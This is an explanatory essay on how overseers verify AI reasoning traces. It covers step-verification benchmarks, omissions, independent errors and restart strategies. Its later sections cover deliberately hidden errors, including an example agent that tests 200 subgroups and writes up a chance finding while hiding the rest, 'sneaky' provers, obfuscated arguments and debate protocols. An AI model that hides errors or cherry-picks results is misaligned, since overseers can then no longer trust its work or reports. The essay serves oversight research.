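A proof has no short final answer to compare with a key, so a verifier has to judge the argument. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers on 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote for 80 recent competition problems, most of which have no short answer. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking the solutions' 1,860 steps, counting a step as wrong if it was false, lacked sufficient support or relied on an earlier mistake.

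The table compares how well some of the tested models detected faulty solutions with how well they identified the first error. Both columns use the same kind of score as *ProcessBench*.

| Verifier | Detecting a faulty solution | Naming the first error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.2 | 2.5 |

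Llama scored 58.0 on the easier *ProcessBench* but 2.5 here. The weaker verifiers failed because they passed almost every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro proved a claim for a single input and then stated that it held in general. A mathematician caught the gap, but Seed-OSS-36B, one of the better open models, accepted the step.

The verifier's method also mattered. Asking it to judge every step, then taking the first one it marked wrong, raised GPT-5's score for naming the first error from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini's from 52.5 to 62.8, but lowered several weaker models' scores. Letting gpt-oss-20B reason for longer raised its score for judging steps from 59.7 to 70.9, while a majority vote among up to 16 quick checks barely helped. An overseer looking for subtle errors should therefore try one careful reading before running many quick checks.

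Newer models do better, and partial formal checks can help them further. In *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 checked 350 olympiad proofs and 200 university-level ones. It correctly identified the first faulty step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 72.3% of the olympiad proofs and 75.0% of the university ones. With help from the proof checker Lean, it reached 81.4% and 84.5%.

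Lean can easily miss a faulty step if it checks too much at once. Suppose a proof argues from *a* to *b* and then from *b* to *c*, but *b* is false. A program that checks only whether *c* follows from *a* may prove it by a different route, without examining the written argument. FaithSieve therefore divides the proof into small transitions, has a model select the suspicious ones, and checks those separately. It uses Lean's result only if another check finds that the formal statement matches the original claim.

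Errors are even harder to find in research papers. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) collected 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. GPT-5.4 mini missed roughly 40% of these errors even after eight attempts, whether it read the paper as written or used the researchers' method.

That method rewrites a proof as short modules, each with its own premises and conclusion, and checks them one at a time. One olympiad solution first showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later step treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign, which doesn't follow, since the set could contain 2 and −3. The mistake is much easier to see when the earlier result is next to the step that uses it than when the two are far apart.

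Barkallah and colleagues also tested the method on AI-written proofs from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians set unpublished problems from their own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) describes how the project set and graded the problems. Referees had identified 24 errors in 16 of the proofs. GPT-5.5 found 54% of these when it read the proofs normally and 66% with the modules, a difference of about three errors. About a quarter of its objections matched no error that the referees had found. Repeating the normal reading found almost no additional errors.

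Some errors are missed because they look like established knowledge. In *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, Sun (2026) had a model judge 21 proofs connected with First Proof, ten of which were invalid. When the model read each proof as a whole, it caught eight of the ten but missed two that relied on false background claims presented in a rigorous style. A stricter procedure, which required a source or proof for every outside result, rejected all ten but also failed to accept three of the 11 valid proofs. One of the three relied on a convention that specialists take for granted.

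Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, found an unsupported claim of this kind in each of eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash. One proof depended entirely on a false claim that Gemini introduced as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". A program that searched for such phrases, with a model to judge the results, found the problem in four of the eight proofs. It missed cases where Gemini applied a real theorem outside the conditions in which it holds. Eight proofs from one mid-range model can't show how common these errors are, but they suggest it would be useful to have verifiers list every outside result a proof uses, with its conditions, and check that the proof meets them.

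A review that finds nothing is weak evidence that a long proof is sound. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes a number theory proof that passed 12 rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex. OSVerify, a system in which one agent proposes errors and another tries to confirm them, then found an error in it while running on an older model. OSVerify also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal model had overlooked in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu helped develop the systems in these notes and selected the examples, so the examples don't show how often OSVerify succeeds.

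### Testing a verifier on subtle errors

An overseer can build these lessons into the test of a verifier:

1. Include faulty traces with right answers and score them separately. Estimating recall to within ten percentage points takes about 100 of them, four times as many as Yeadon and colleagues had.
2. Have the verifier record its verdict and the faulty step before it sees any reference. If it then sees the answer, record the second verdict beside the first. Have it reconsider some traces without the answer, to measure how often it changes its mind anyway.
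3. Report detection, exact localization and false alarms separately, and compare detection with the score of a program that only compares answers.
4. On some traces, swap the reference for a false one, both to match wrong answers and to contradict right ones. If the verdict changes, the verifier was relying on the reference.

Results from verifiers that can't see the reference answer are the best guide to ordinary work, where there is seldom a trusted answer. When there is one, a program can compare it with the model's answer while the verifier reads the reasoning trace without seeing the reference. The overseer then knows whether each flag came from the verifier's reading of the trace or from the answer comparison.

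### When a harmless false step is worth a person's time

Most of the errors in the physics traces that reached the right answer didn't harm the result. In eight of the 24 traces, the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach. In seven, the error was in a side remark, such as an incorrect description of a wave's phase when the question asked only for its amplitude. In another seven, it was a calculation mistake that didn't affect the answer. In the remaining two, the argument itself failed.

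Investigating every flag would therefore waste a lot of effort. Without the reference, the average verifier flagged about 12 of these 24 traces and 45 of the 130 sound ones. A person who read all 57 flagged traces would find at most two failed arguments. Fable 5 would have raised only about five false alarms on the sound traces, but most of its correct flags would probably still have been for harmless errors.

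An overseer can reduce this work by asking what each error affects. The prompt in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) requires a verifier to quote the faulty passage and explain how the error invalidates something the solution needs, such as a theorem's conditions or the final answer. The overseer can send flags with a plausible explanation to a person and only record the rest. The explanation may be wrong, so someone should also check a sample of the recorded flags.

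How strict an overseer should be depends on how the work will be used. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that the third batch of First Proof allowed a proof to pass with minor errors that were easy to correct. That is reasonable if the overseer needs only the theorem. A false step that doesn't affect the result is still worth a person's time when someone may use the false claim for another purpose. In the tile order, the wrong delivery date doesn't affect the number of boxes, but it matters if the customer hires a tiler for this week. In one of the physics traces, the same extra factor, either 1 or −1, appeared in two parts of a calculation and cancelled out, but anyone who reused only one part could get the wrong sign.

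A false step also deserves attention if the trace will become training data, or if the same step keeps appearing in different traces, because it will eventually affect an answer. In either case, the overseer should correct the claim in place or attach a note instead of sending back a trace whose answer is already right.

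## When no single step is the error

The fault in some reasoning traces has no single location, unlike a subtle error, which has one even if the verifier overlooks it. This can happen, without any intent to deceive, when the model never considered something it needed, made several unrelated errors, relied on many slightly doubtful steps, or combined parts that don't fit together. A verifier required to give one step number will probably give one anyway.

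### Something the model never considered

Suppose the customer in the tile example had also mentioned underfloor heating. The purchasing agent calculates the area correctly and orders 18 boxes, but never checks whether the tiles tolerate heat. Each step is correct on its own. A verifier could mark step 8, where the agent places the order, as the error, but an agent that receives only "step 8" has no reason to think of the heating. The verifier should instead name the missing check and the step it must come before, such as "Before step 8, check that the tiles suit underfloor heating."

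Models often miss omissions because there is no text to object to. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), models identified contradictions in 100% of calls but omissions in only 28.4%. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in clinical notes in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They measured how reliably a model scored a flawed note below the correct version, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight setups, reliability ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only from 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Evidence on people is mixed. Omissions were also the hardest errors for human readers in *Critical or Compliant?*, but Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

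In tests by Fox and colleagues, the remedy that helped was having a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check each one against the note. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt covering both steps flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. Most omissions still went undetected, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere.

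A model shouldn't write the list without help. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers that researchers had altered. They caught 71 to 86% of the wrong entries, but the two smaller models restored only 10 to 15% of the deleted ones. The largest restored 37.5%, but it also added more than five unsupported entries to each list that was already complete. An overseer should build the list from the customer's request, the relevant policy and past failures. For recurring work, a person does this once, and each trace then needs one check per item. The list will still omit anything nobody thought of.

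The list should contain only what could change the result, not every line of working. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that models passed 78 to 99% of solutions from which researchers had deleted a required calculation. Passing such a solution is often defensible, because a reader can infer the deleted step from the rest.

When a verifier reports an omission also matters. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) describes a system that finds omissions by subtracting the steps it has seen from the required ones. It confirms an omission only when the video ends, because the person may still do the step before then. A verifier following an agent live should likewise respond to a missing check with a reminder until the agent is about to do something irreversible.

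Even correctly locating an error may not help the model recover what is missing. In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that keeps written records of its conversations. They planted errors in its memory and asked it to diagnose and repair 247 resulting failures over up to five rounds. After the first round, the only feedback was that its answer was still wrong. Locating an error meant naming the stage where it began: writing a record, updating it, retrieving it or answering.

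| Planted error | Stage located | Right answer recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Omission: the record no longer contains the fact | 68% | 30% |
| Distortion: the record gives a wrong value | 57% | 67% |

The researchers don't explain the reversal, and the omission rates are based on only about three dozen failures. Perhaps naming the stage tells the assistant where a fact disappeared but not which fact to restore. In one successful case, the researchers had replaced a figure with "by a significant amount". A separate check found that the record didn't give the amount. The assistant then rewrote the record from the original conversation, which restored the figure of 20–40%.

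The diagnosis also has to identify the right missing item. In another test, some questions asked for a total over several conversations. In 22 of its 27 failures on these questions, the assistant listed the total itself as the missing fact, and 18 of those 22 diagnoses placed the error at the writing stage. But no single record should have contained the total, and the assistant needed a list of the items to add up.

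### Several independent errors

Suppose the purchasing agent rounds down to 17 boxes in step 7 and then sends the order to the customer's old address in step 8. Neither mistake caused the other, and the order still fails if only one is corrected. The verifier should return both errors, each with the later steps that depend on it. If the overseer cuts the trace at step 7 and mentions only the rounding, the agent will redo step 8 but may well use the old address again.

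Independent errors seem to be common in long runs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a second, independent fault in 34 of 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In eight of the 34, that fault was in the software running the agents. Claude annotated the runs, and the study did not measure how well it agreed with people using the same instructions. However, 88 of the runs already had human labels for the decisive step, and Claude placed the start of the fault within one step of that label in 59% of them. Independent mistakes may also explain some of the five ReplayRCA failures that no model repaired.

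Correcting the first error in a model's answer may not prevent all the later ones. *From Architecture to Output* (Sadi, Tasin and Naeem, 2026) tested this on 111 answers to obscure factual questions. In each answer, one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. The researchers replaced the wrong fact with the right one, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

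As a control, the researchers inserted a different wrong fact, which worked about as well as the right one. Among the 97 answers that the models continued in both conditions, 60.8% had no later errors after the new wrong fact, compared with 54.6% after the right one (p = 0.38). The improvement therefore didn't depend on the inserted fact being true. The researchers had also selected answers with later errors, so almost any fresh continuation might have contained fewer.

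The result may not hold for subjects that models usually get right. When asked directly, the models got only two of the 111 questions right, and one small model wrote 72 of the answers. A drop in later errors also doesn't show that the verifier found their cause, and almost half of the corrected answers still contained an error.

To separate new errors from consequences of old ones, a verifier needs to know which steps rely on which. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses the term "accumulation error" for a step that is valid on its own but rests on a wrong premise. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) labels a later step wrong if it builds on the error, and right if it corrects the error or starts a sound new approach. Other datasets don't address how to label later steps. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational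 Graph* (2025), researchers discarded every step after the first mistake, so a verifier trained only on such data gets no examples of a second error.

A dependency graph records these links, but it takes a lot of computation to build. ReasonDiag's premise tree, for example, takes a separate call to GPT-5 for each checkable step, and each call includes the reasoning so far. For a 64-step trace, the calls together include about as much text as reading the whole trace 32 times. The graph also can't show a consideration that the model left out, because no step contains it.

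Locating and repairing errors in repeated rounds requires no graph, but the returns diminish. In the MemDoctor experiment, the assistant recovered 67 answers in the first round, 36 in the second, 23 in each of the next two, and about four in the fifth. Each wrong answer came from one planted error, but when there are several errors, every repair has to work. If each repair independently succeeds 60% of the time, one attempt at each of three errors corrects all three about 22% of the time (0.6³).

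Rounds of correction also make some right answers wrong when nobody can tell the assistant which answers are wrong. In ordinary use, up to three rounds of MemDoctor corrected 94 of 467 wrong answers and made 44 of 1,244 right ones wrong, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. By the earlier break-even formula, the same loop would lower accuracy if the assistant were already right more than about 85% of the time.

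### Many small doubts

Suppose a model dates an unsigned letter through 40 inferences about its paper, its handwriting and the people it mentions. The argument needs all 40, and each is 98% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is

0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45.

The argument has about a 55% chance of containing an error, yet a flag on any particular step would be a false alarm 98% of the time. Even if the overseer learns that there is an error, the chance that a given step is wrong rises only from 2% to about 3.6% (0.02 ÷ 0.55).

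Steps are independent if learning whether one is right doesn't change the probability that the others are. Often they aren't independent. If all 40 inferences rely on one catalogue, and the only doubt is whether the catalogue is genuine, they are all right or all wrong together, so the chance that all are right is 98%, the same as for any one of them. At the other extreme, if no two steps are ever wrong at the same time, the chance is 1 − 40 × 0.02, or 20%. Without knowing how the doubts are related, the overseer can say only that the chance is between 20% and 98%.

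People who assess safety arguments for engineered systems have the same problem. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) multiplies the confidence in each claim if the claims are independent. Otherwise, it adds up the doubts to get an upper limit on the doubt in the conclusion. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes this sum as relatively pessimistic and best suited to small arguments in which confidence is high. With 50 steps at 98% confidence each, the doubts add up to 100%, so the limit is uninformative.

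An overseer can avoid assuming independence by asking the verifier how likely each step is to be right if every earlier step is right. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance that the whole argument is right, provided they are accurate. But small inaccuracies can change the result a lot. Over 40 steps, a 98% chance for each step gives 45%, while a 99% chance gives 67%. Estimating a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled steps, so in practice the result will be a rough guide.

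The verifier should estimate the probability that the whole argument is right and list the steps that contribute most of the doubt. If 35 steps are each 99.9% likely to be right and the other five are each 90% likely, the whole argument is 57% likely to be right. Confirming or correcting those five raises that to 97%. But if all 40 steps are 98% likely to be right, confirming or correcting any five raises the probability only from 45% to 49%, and reaching 90% would take 35.

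When doubt is spread this evenly, checking single steps is inefficient. The overseer could ask for a shorter argument, or for a second one that reaches the same conclusion by a different route. If the two arguments each have a 45% chance of being sound, and their errors are independent, there is about a 70% chance that at least one is sound. Someone could also deliberately hide a false step in such a chain, as in an obfuscated argument, but an honest model can make a false step just by reasoning at length.

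### Parts that don't fit together

Two agents can each do acceptable work that fails when combined. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent writes a function that returns a list, while another writes code that expects a dictionary, a collection of labelled entries. Either format would have worked if both agents had used it. The verifier should return the two conflicting steps and the assumption where they differ, so someone can decide which format to use.

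The researchers built 155 programming tasks in which two people separately request changes to the same code. In tasks where the requests competed for the same code, one Claude Opus 4.8 agent that received both requests satisfied both 62% of the time. Two agents working in parallel, unaware of each other, succeeded 16% of the time. Where the two parts only had to share an interface, the single agent succeeded 86% of the time and the parallel agents 57%. The parallel agents generally passed their own tests, so checking each agent's work separately would have missed most of these failures. Letting the agents exchange messages closed only a small part of the gap, because some read messages too late and others agreed on a design but didn't follow it. *CooperBench* (2026) describes similar broken agreements.

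These tasks were designed to cause conflicts, so the rates don't show how often conflicts occur in practice. Xia, Wu and Park (2026), in *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, found interference in 97% of runs on tasks built to cause it, but in only one of 834 runs based on real pairs of changes to the Django software. The real changes had already been accepted into the project, so people may have resolved many conflicts before then.

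Pointing out the conflict may not be enough to repair it. In Chacón Sartori's *The Specification Gap* (2026), two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote half of a program from minimal instructions, one having to prefer lists and the other dictionaries. Giving a report of the conflicts to the agent that merged the halves did not improve the result, but giving it the full specification raised the share of tests passed to 88.9%, about as high as a single agent scored. Xia and colleagues, however, recovered 82% of runs with a message describing the other agent's completed change. The message may have helped because it made clear what the new code had to work with, whereas a list of conflicts leaves open which side should change.

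The easiest remedy is probably to settle shared formats and assumptions before dividing the work. Someone also has to test the combined result. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which the first test of the combined work had nine failures. It also describes agents that declared a task complete without fully checking the combined result.

### Restarting from the plan

Sometimes the error has a location, but it comes so early that nothing before it is worth keeping. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. LLaMA-2-7B-chat multiplied 16 by 3, subtracted 3 and then 4, and multiplied the result by $2, which gave $82 instead of $18. All four equations are true. The mistake is multiplying in the first step, so cutting the trace there means starting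 again.

In 67.1% of LLaMA-2-7B-chat's failed traces, every equation was true. A retry corrected only 12.3% of wrong answers, so even a perfect detector choosing 540 answers to retry would have recovered only about 66 of the 1,319 questions. The model is old and weak, and newer ones should do better. But if a model has chosen the wrong method, the verifier should identify the method as the error rather than return the step number of the first calculation.

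The agent runs annotated by Claude have a similar pattern. The fault typically began 18% of the way through the run. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimate that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan, a task description or a rule for when to stop that the restored agent would have followed again. When agents responded to a problem, they usually changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it. None of these responses fully removed the fault.

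The study also estimates which safeguards could have caught each fault. An independent judge reading evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the fault in 74% of runs, and a fixed statement of the task and its limits could have caught it in 67%. These figures are Claude's judgements about existing records, and nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place.

A restart should begin with the original task and the list of requirements, without the old plan, because a wrong opening can mislead a model. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave two models their own correct reasoning as an opening, with the answer either intact or slightly changed. Changing the answer lowered one model's final accuracy from 94.8% to 28.5% and the other's from 71.4% to 37.0%.

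Starting again discards sound work and requires someone to check a whole new trace. The model can use less computation if it writes several openings and continues only the promising ones. Liao and colleagues generated 64 short openings per question, scored them with a process reward model, and continued only the best. This matched the accuracy of a majority vote among 64 full traces with up to 70% less computation. The method works only if the scorer can detect a bad plan, which a verifier that only checks equations can't.

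### Judging the argument as a whole

A verifier can also test an argument as a whole, without looking for a faulty step. Hegde changed one number in the question, applied the method in the trace to the new number, and compared the result with the model's own answer to the changed question. When the price of an egg rose from $2 to $5, the written method gave $205, but the model answered $450. The mismatch showed that the model wasn't consistently following the method it had written.

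This test takes only one more question to the model. Among the 847 traces where the test could be run, those that passed were right 60.6% of the time, compared with 31.6% overall. But the test rejected 45.5% of the right traces, so it is better for choosing which traces to read than for deciding which to accept. It also doesn't give the model a location to repair. For important work, the overseer may need an expert to solve the problem separately and compare the conclusions, which can take more work than reading the trace.

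### When to abandon repair by location

Checking a repair after backtracking takes about half as much reading as checking a whole trace, so checking two repairs takes about as much as checking a fresh attempt. If the verifier finds another independent error after the second repair, restarting is usually better.

In some cases the overseer should give up on repair by location sooner:

- If the missing consideration would have changed the plan, the model should restart with that consideration added to the task.
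- If two parts conflict and the instructions don't settle which should change, the people who made the requests have to decide.
- If doubt is spread over more steps than the overseer can afford to check, the model should look for a different argument. If it can't find one, the overseer should treat the conclusion as unconfirmed.
- If a restart repeats the same mistake, a person should write the plan or take over the task.

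## When the error is hidden on purpose

A model can have a reason to leave an error in its work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun et al., 2026) gives the example of an AI agent doing a social science research project. The agent could calculate statistics for hundreds of subgroups and then analyse whichever is most surprising. If it tests 200 subgroups at the usual 5% threshold and none has a real effect, about ten will look significant by chance. An agent that has learned that striking findings please its users may write up one of the ten and leave the other 199 tests out of its trace.

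Every step that remains in the trace can be correct. A verifier would see a reasonable question, a sound calculation and a significant result.

### What happens to the four premises

The case for oversight by location assumed that a model reliably repairs its errors once it is told where they are, but a repair trial measures this only for a model that is trying to repair them. If the overseer tells the research agent that its finding is unsound, the agent can delete it and write up another of the ten. The new finding is no better than the old one, even though the verifier identified the right step and the agent did as it was told.

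A model that left an error in on purpose may know exactly where it is, whereas the method also assumes that the model can't locate its own errors. The overseer then lacks an honest report, and asking the model to search its own reasoning trace won't produce one.

Deliberate errors are also harder for outside verifiers to find, because the author can choose which kind to leave. Suppose a verifier finds 90% of calculation errors but only 30% of unsupported assumptions, and that 80% of accidental errors are calculation errors and the rest are unsupported assumptions. It finds 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 78%, of accidental errors. If an author leaves only unsupported assumptions, the same verifier finds 30% of them. An overseer who tested the verifier on accidental errors would expect it to find 78%.

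The weakest premise, that the overseer can trust the repaired work, is weaker still when the author has hidden the fault.

### Finding the real flaw in a convincing argument

*FindTheFlaws* points out that most research on debate, critique and similar methods has measured whether judges reach the right verdict, and much less has measured whether they identify the real flaw. In one of the benchmark's tests, models read arguments about whether a computer program was correct and had to explain what was wrong with the flawed ones. The best model's explanation matched the experts' in 76.8% of cases. When the arguments reached the right verdict about the program but misdescribed its errors, the rate was 40.1% for the best model and 26.4% for human experts. The experts' low agreement suggests that some of these cases were ambiguous. Still, the result fits what Yeadon and colleagues found in physics,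 where verifiers were much more likely to miss an error if the final answer was right. An author who wants to hide a false step may therefore have a better chance if the conclusion is true.

The benchmark also includes 191 deliberately flawed solutions that experts wrote for graduate-level science questions. The best model identified the first error in 69.1% of them, compared with 87.4% of 95 flawed model-generated solutions to mathematics questions. The difference in subject may explain much of this gap. The researchers warn that the errors in their datasets may differ from those of deceptive models, and they did not test repair.

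Prover-verifier games are meant to train models to write arguments that are easier to check. The prover, a strong but untrusted model, has to justify its answer to the verifier, a weaker model that the overseer trusts. *FindTheFlaws* recounts that Kirchner and colleagues developed this in 2024 into a training method that encourages reasoning people or small models can check accurately, a property they call legibility. They also trained a "sneaky" prover to write wrong but convincing solutions.

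The sneaky prover may be the more useful half of the idea for an overseer, because it supplies errors that are meant to be convincing. Legibility has a weakness on hard problems. If people begin to misjudge a prover's solutions as the problems get harder, the problems could be beyond them, or the prover could have started to win with specious arguments. *FindTheFlaws* argues that telling these apart requires solutions whose errors experts have already marked. In general, training a model against a verifier can teach it to hide errors as well as to avoid them.

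### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

Some false arguments can't be successfully challenged, even by a capable opponent who knows they are false. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes tests of debate with human debaters and judges, mainly on physics questions. Barnes and Christiano improved the rules to deal with evasive answers, ambiguous claims and several other dishonest tactics, but they found no remedy for the obfuscated argument, a long argument for a false conclusion in which no participant can point to the faulty step.

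Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has found the primes, but a quick test can show, without revealing them, that the number isn't prime. Suppose Alice, who is dishonest, claims that the number has no factors, and Bob has to refute her.

1. Bob runs the quick test and knows that Alice is wrong.
2. Alice splits her claim in two: there is no factor below some number *X*, and there is no factor above it.
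3. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. To know which, he would need to know where the factors are, and nobody can work that out in a reasonable time.
4. Bob guesses. Alice splits the range he chose into two smaller ranges, and he has to guess again.
5. The debate ends at a range small enough for the judge to check. It almost certainly contains no factor, so Alice wins.

Bisection worked for the ledger of 64 payments because a bank statement showed which half contained the error. Bob has no equivalent, so he has to guess. If Alice's claim ends in 64 ranges and only one contains a factor, his six guesses lead him to that range one time in 64. With about a million ranges, he needs 20 guesses and his chance is about one in a million. He would do just as well by picking a range at random. Basic debate and refereed delegation can reduce a dispute to one step only because somebody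 can tell at each stage which part to pursue.

The judge can't take Bob's word that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument. Either way, the judge sees a long argument that one debater says is very probably right and the other says probably contains a mistake. Checking a few steps barely helps. Suppose the judge thinks a 1,000-step argument is equally likely to be sound or to have exactly one false step. He checks 100 steps at random and finds nothing wrong. A flawed argument would pass this check 90% of the time, so the probability of a flaw falls only from 50% to 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or 47%.

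Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would defeat debate in practice. Bob might persuade the judge that finding factors is far harder than checking a proof that the quick test works, so failing to find a mistake in Alice's argument is weaker evidence that it is sound than failing to find one in his. The physics questions worried them more. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied, and the only obvious way to find the flaw was to check every part.

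The honest arguments on the same questions were not much easier to judge. Two of them had around 30 parts when less than half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single part, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

A model can write an obfuscated argument without knowing where it fails. It can rely on supporting claims that sound reasonable and would probably be true if the conclusion were. If the conclusion is false, some of these claims are likely to be false too, but the model may not know which, so it may be unable to tell the overseer where the error is even if it is willing to confess. Both debaters do know that the argument contains an error, whereas nobody knows whether there is one in an honest author's chain of 40 slightly doubtful steps.

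Barnes and Christiano concluded that an overseer can trust two kinds of argument: those small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, and those robust enough to be right unless they contain many flaws. They believed that many important decisions have no justification of either kind.

### Making the author find the opponent's mistake

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the opponent, Bob, estimates how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and no longer has to say where her argument fails. Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

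1. Alice, the prover, splits her main claim into smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how they depend on one another.
3. Alice picks one claim to pursue and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the claim she picked until a person can judge what is left.

Alice gains an amount equal to the size of Bob's mistake if she is right about its direction, and loses that amount if she is wrong. In each round, the protocol also scores Bob on whether his probability for a claim fits the probabilities he gives for its parts. The stakes grow each round, so Bob can't profit by lying early and telling the truth later.

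Suppose Alice's argument needs ten claims, exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true and says that one of them must be false, so he rejects her conclusion. Alice picks a claim and says that 90% is too low. She gains 0.1 if the claim is true, which happens nine times in ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gains nothing. If all ten claims were true and Bob gave the same estimates, she would gain 0.1 whichever claim she picked.

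The paper proves two guarantees. They depend on *d*, the number of rounds, and *ρ*, a measure of how fragile the argument is. An honest prover who can answer every claim in her argument and keeps its fragility within *ρ* has an expected payoff of at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1), however much computing power the estimator has. For any strategy a dishonest prover might use, there is an estimator who holds her average payoff to at most

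P(correct)/*ρ*^(*d*+1) + *η*,

where P(correct) is how often her original answers are right and *η* is a margin that the estimator can shrink with more computation. A prover trained to maximise her payoff therefore has a reason to give right answers.

The condition on fragility is called stability. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has a probability of at most *ε* of flipping between true and false, the conclusion flips with probability at most *ρε*. In the example with ten claims, *ρ* is 10 because one change is enough to overturn the conclusion. With 1,000 necessary claims, *ρ* is 1,000, and an honest Alice would gain only 0.001 per claim, too little to notice in training.

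Only the honest prover's guarantee requires stability. The protocol rejects an argument that is too fragile, whether or not it is true, which the researchers describe as erring on the side of safety. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability by conditional probabilities. The July 2026 revision uses the overall probability of each claim instead.

### Objections to prover-estimator debate

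Barnes, replying on the AI Alignment Forum, praised the technical work but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also called the title a bit misleading. The problem she and Christiano had described was how to tell a long, honest argument from a long, dishonest one. A protocol that rejects both protects the overseer from the dishonest argument but loses the honest one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues agree that their protocol can't distinguish the two when the argument is unstable. How serious this is depends on how many important truths have a stable argument, which the theory can't settle.

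The guarantee against dishonest provers is also less practical than it sounds:

- It shows that a good estimator exists but gives no usable way to build one. The construction in the proof needs the true answers at every stage, and getting these would take an exponential amount of computation.
- The bound on the estimator's work contains a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of claims in each split. With two claims the factor is 64, and with ten it is about a billion.
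- The estimator can use the prover's own abilities as often as it needs to. The theorem doesn't cover a prover who knows things that the estimator has no access to.
- It holds on average over many questions, so a dishonest prover may still win on some of them.

Systematic mistakes by the human judge remain an open problem, as in the earlier debate protocols. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that provers might hide information in how they word the smaller claims.

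### Fragile and robust arguments

Li and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, remove some of these limits with a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into parts and states which are true. If Bob shows that her argument is too fragile, she loses. Otherwise, he picks a part at random to pursue, with probabilities he calculates from the argument's structure. He doesn't need to know which part is false or estimate how likely each one is to be false.

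Suppose Alice claims that most of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption, and says that 66 of them do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 support it, so at least 17 of her 66 claims about individual papers are false. Checking ten of those claims at random will find at least one false one 96% of the time. If she had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim could reverse the majority, and ten checks might find it only 20% of the time, so Bob would object that this version is too fragile.

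When each paper needs its own argument, the debate has several levels, and Bob's chance of following a false claim is at least 1/*ρ* at each one. With *ρ* = 4, he catches a lie at least one time in 16 over two levels and one time in 1,024 over five. To catch it 95% of the time, the overseer would have to run the debate about 47 times for two levels and 3,000 times for five, with one human judgement at the end of each run. That is a lot of judgements for one trace, though far fewer than the 9.5 billion or so needed to check every part of five levels with 99 branches each.

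Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it learns about the steps only by asking for human judgements of them. For an argument of 64 steps that must all be right, a checker needs at least 52 such judgements to reach the correct verdict 90% of the time. Most reasoning traces are arguments of this kind, so an overseer who suspects the author, and has no opponent who can locate the flaw, can't do much better than reading nearly every step.

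Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and reserving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence. For code, they compare the estimator to a reviewer who can't find a bug but can see where bugs are likely, and who asks the author for tests. An overseer could likewise ask for evidence that would still support the claim if any one item were removed. The items have to be independent, though, because sixty-six papers that all use the same faulty dataset provide no more support than one.

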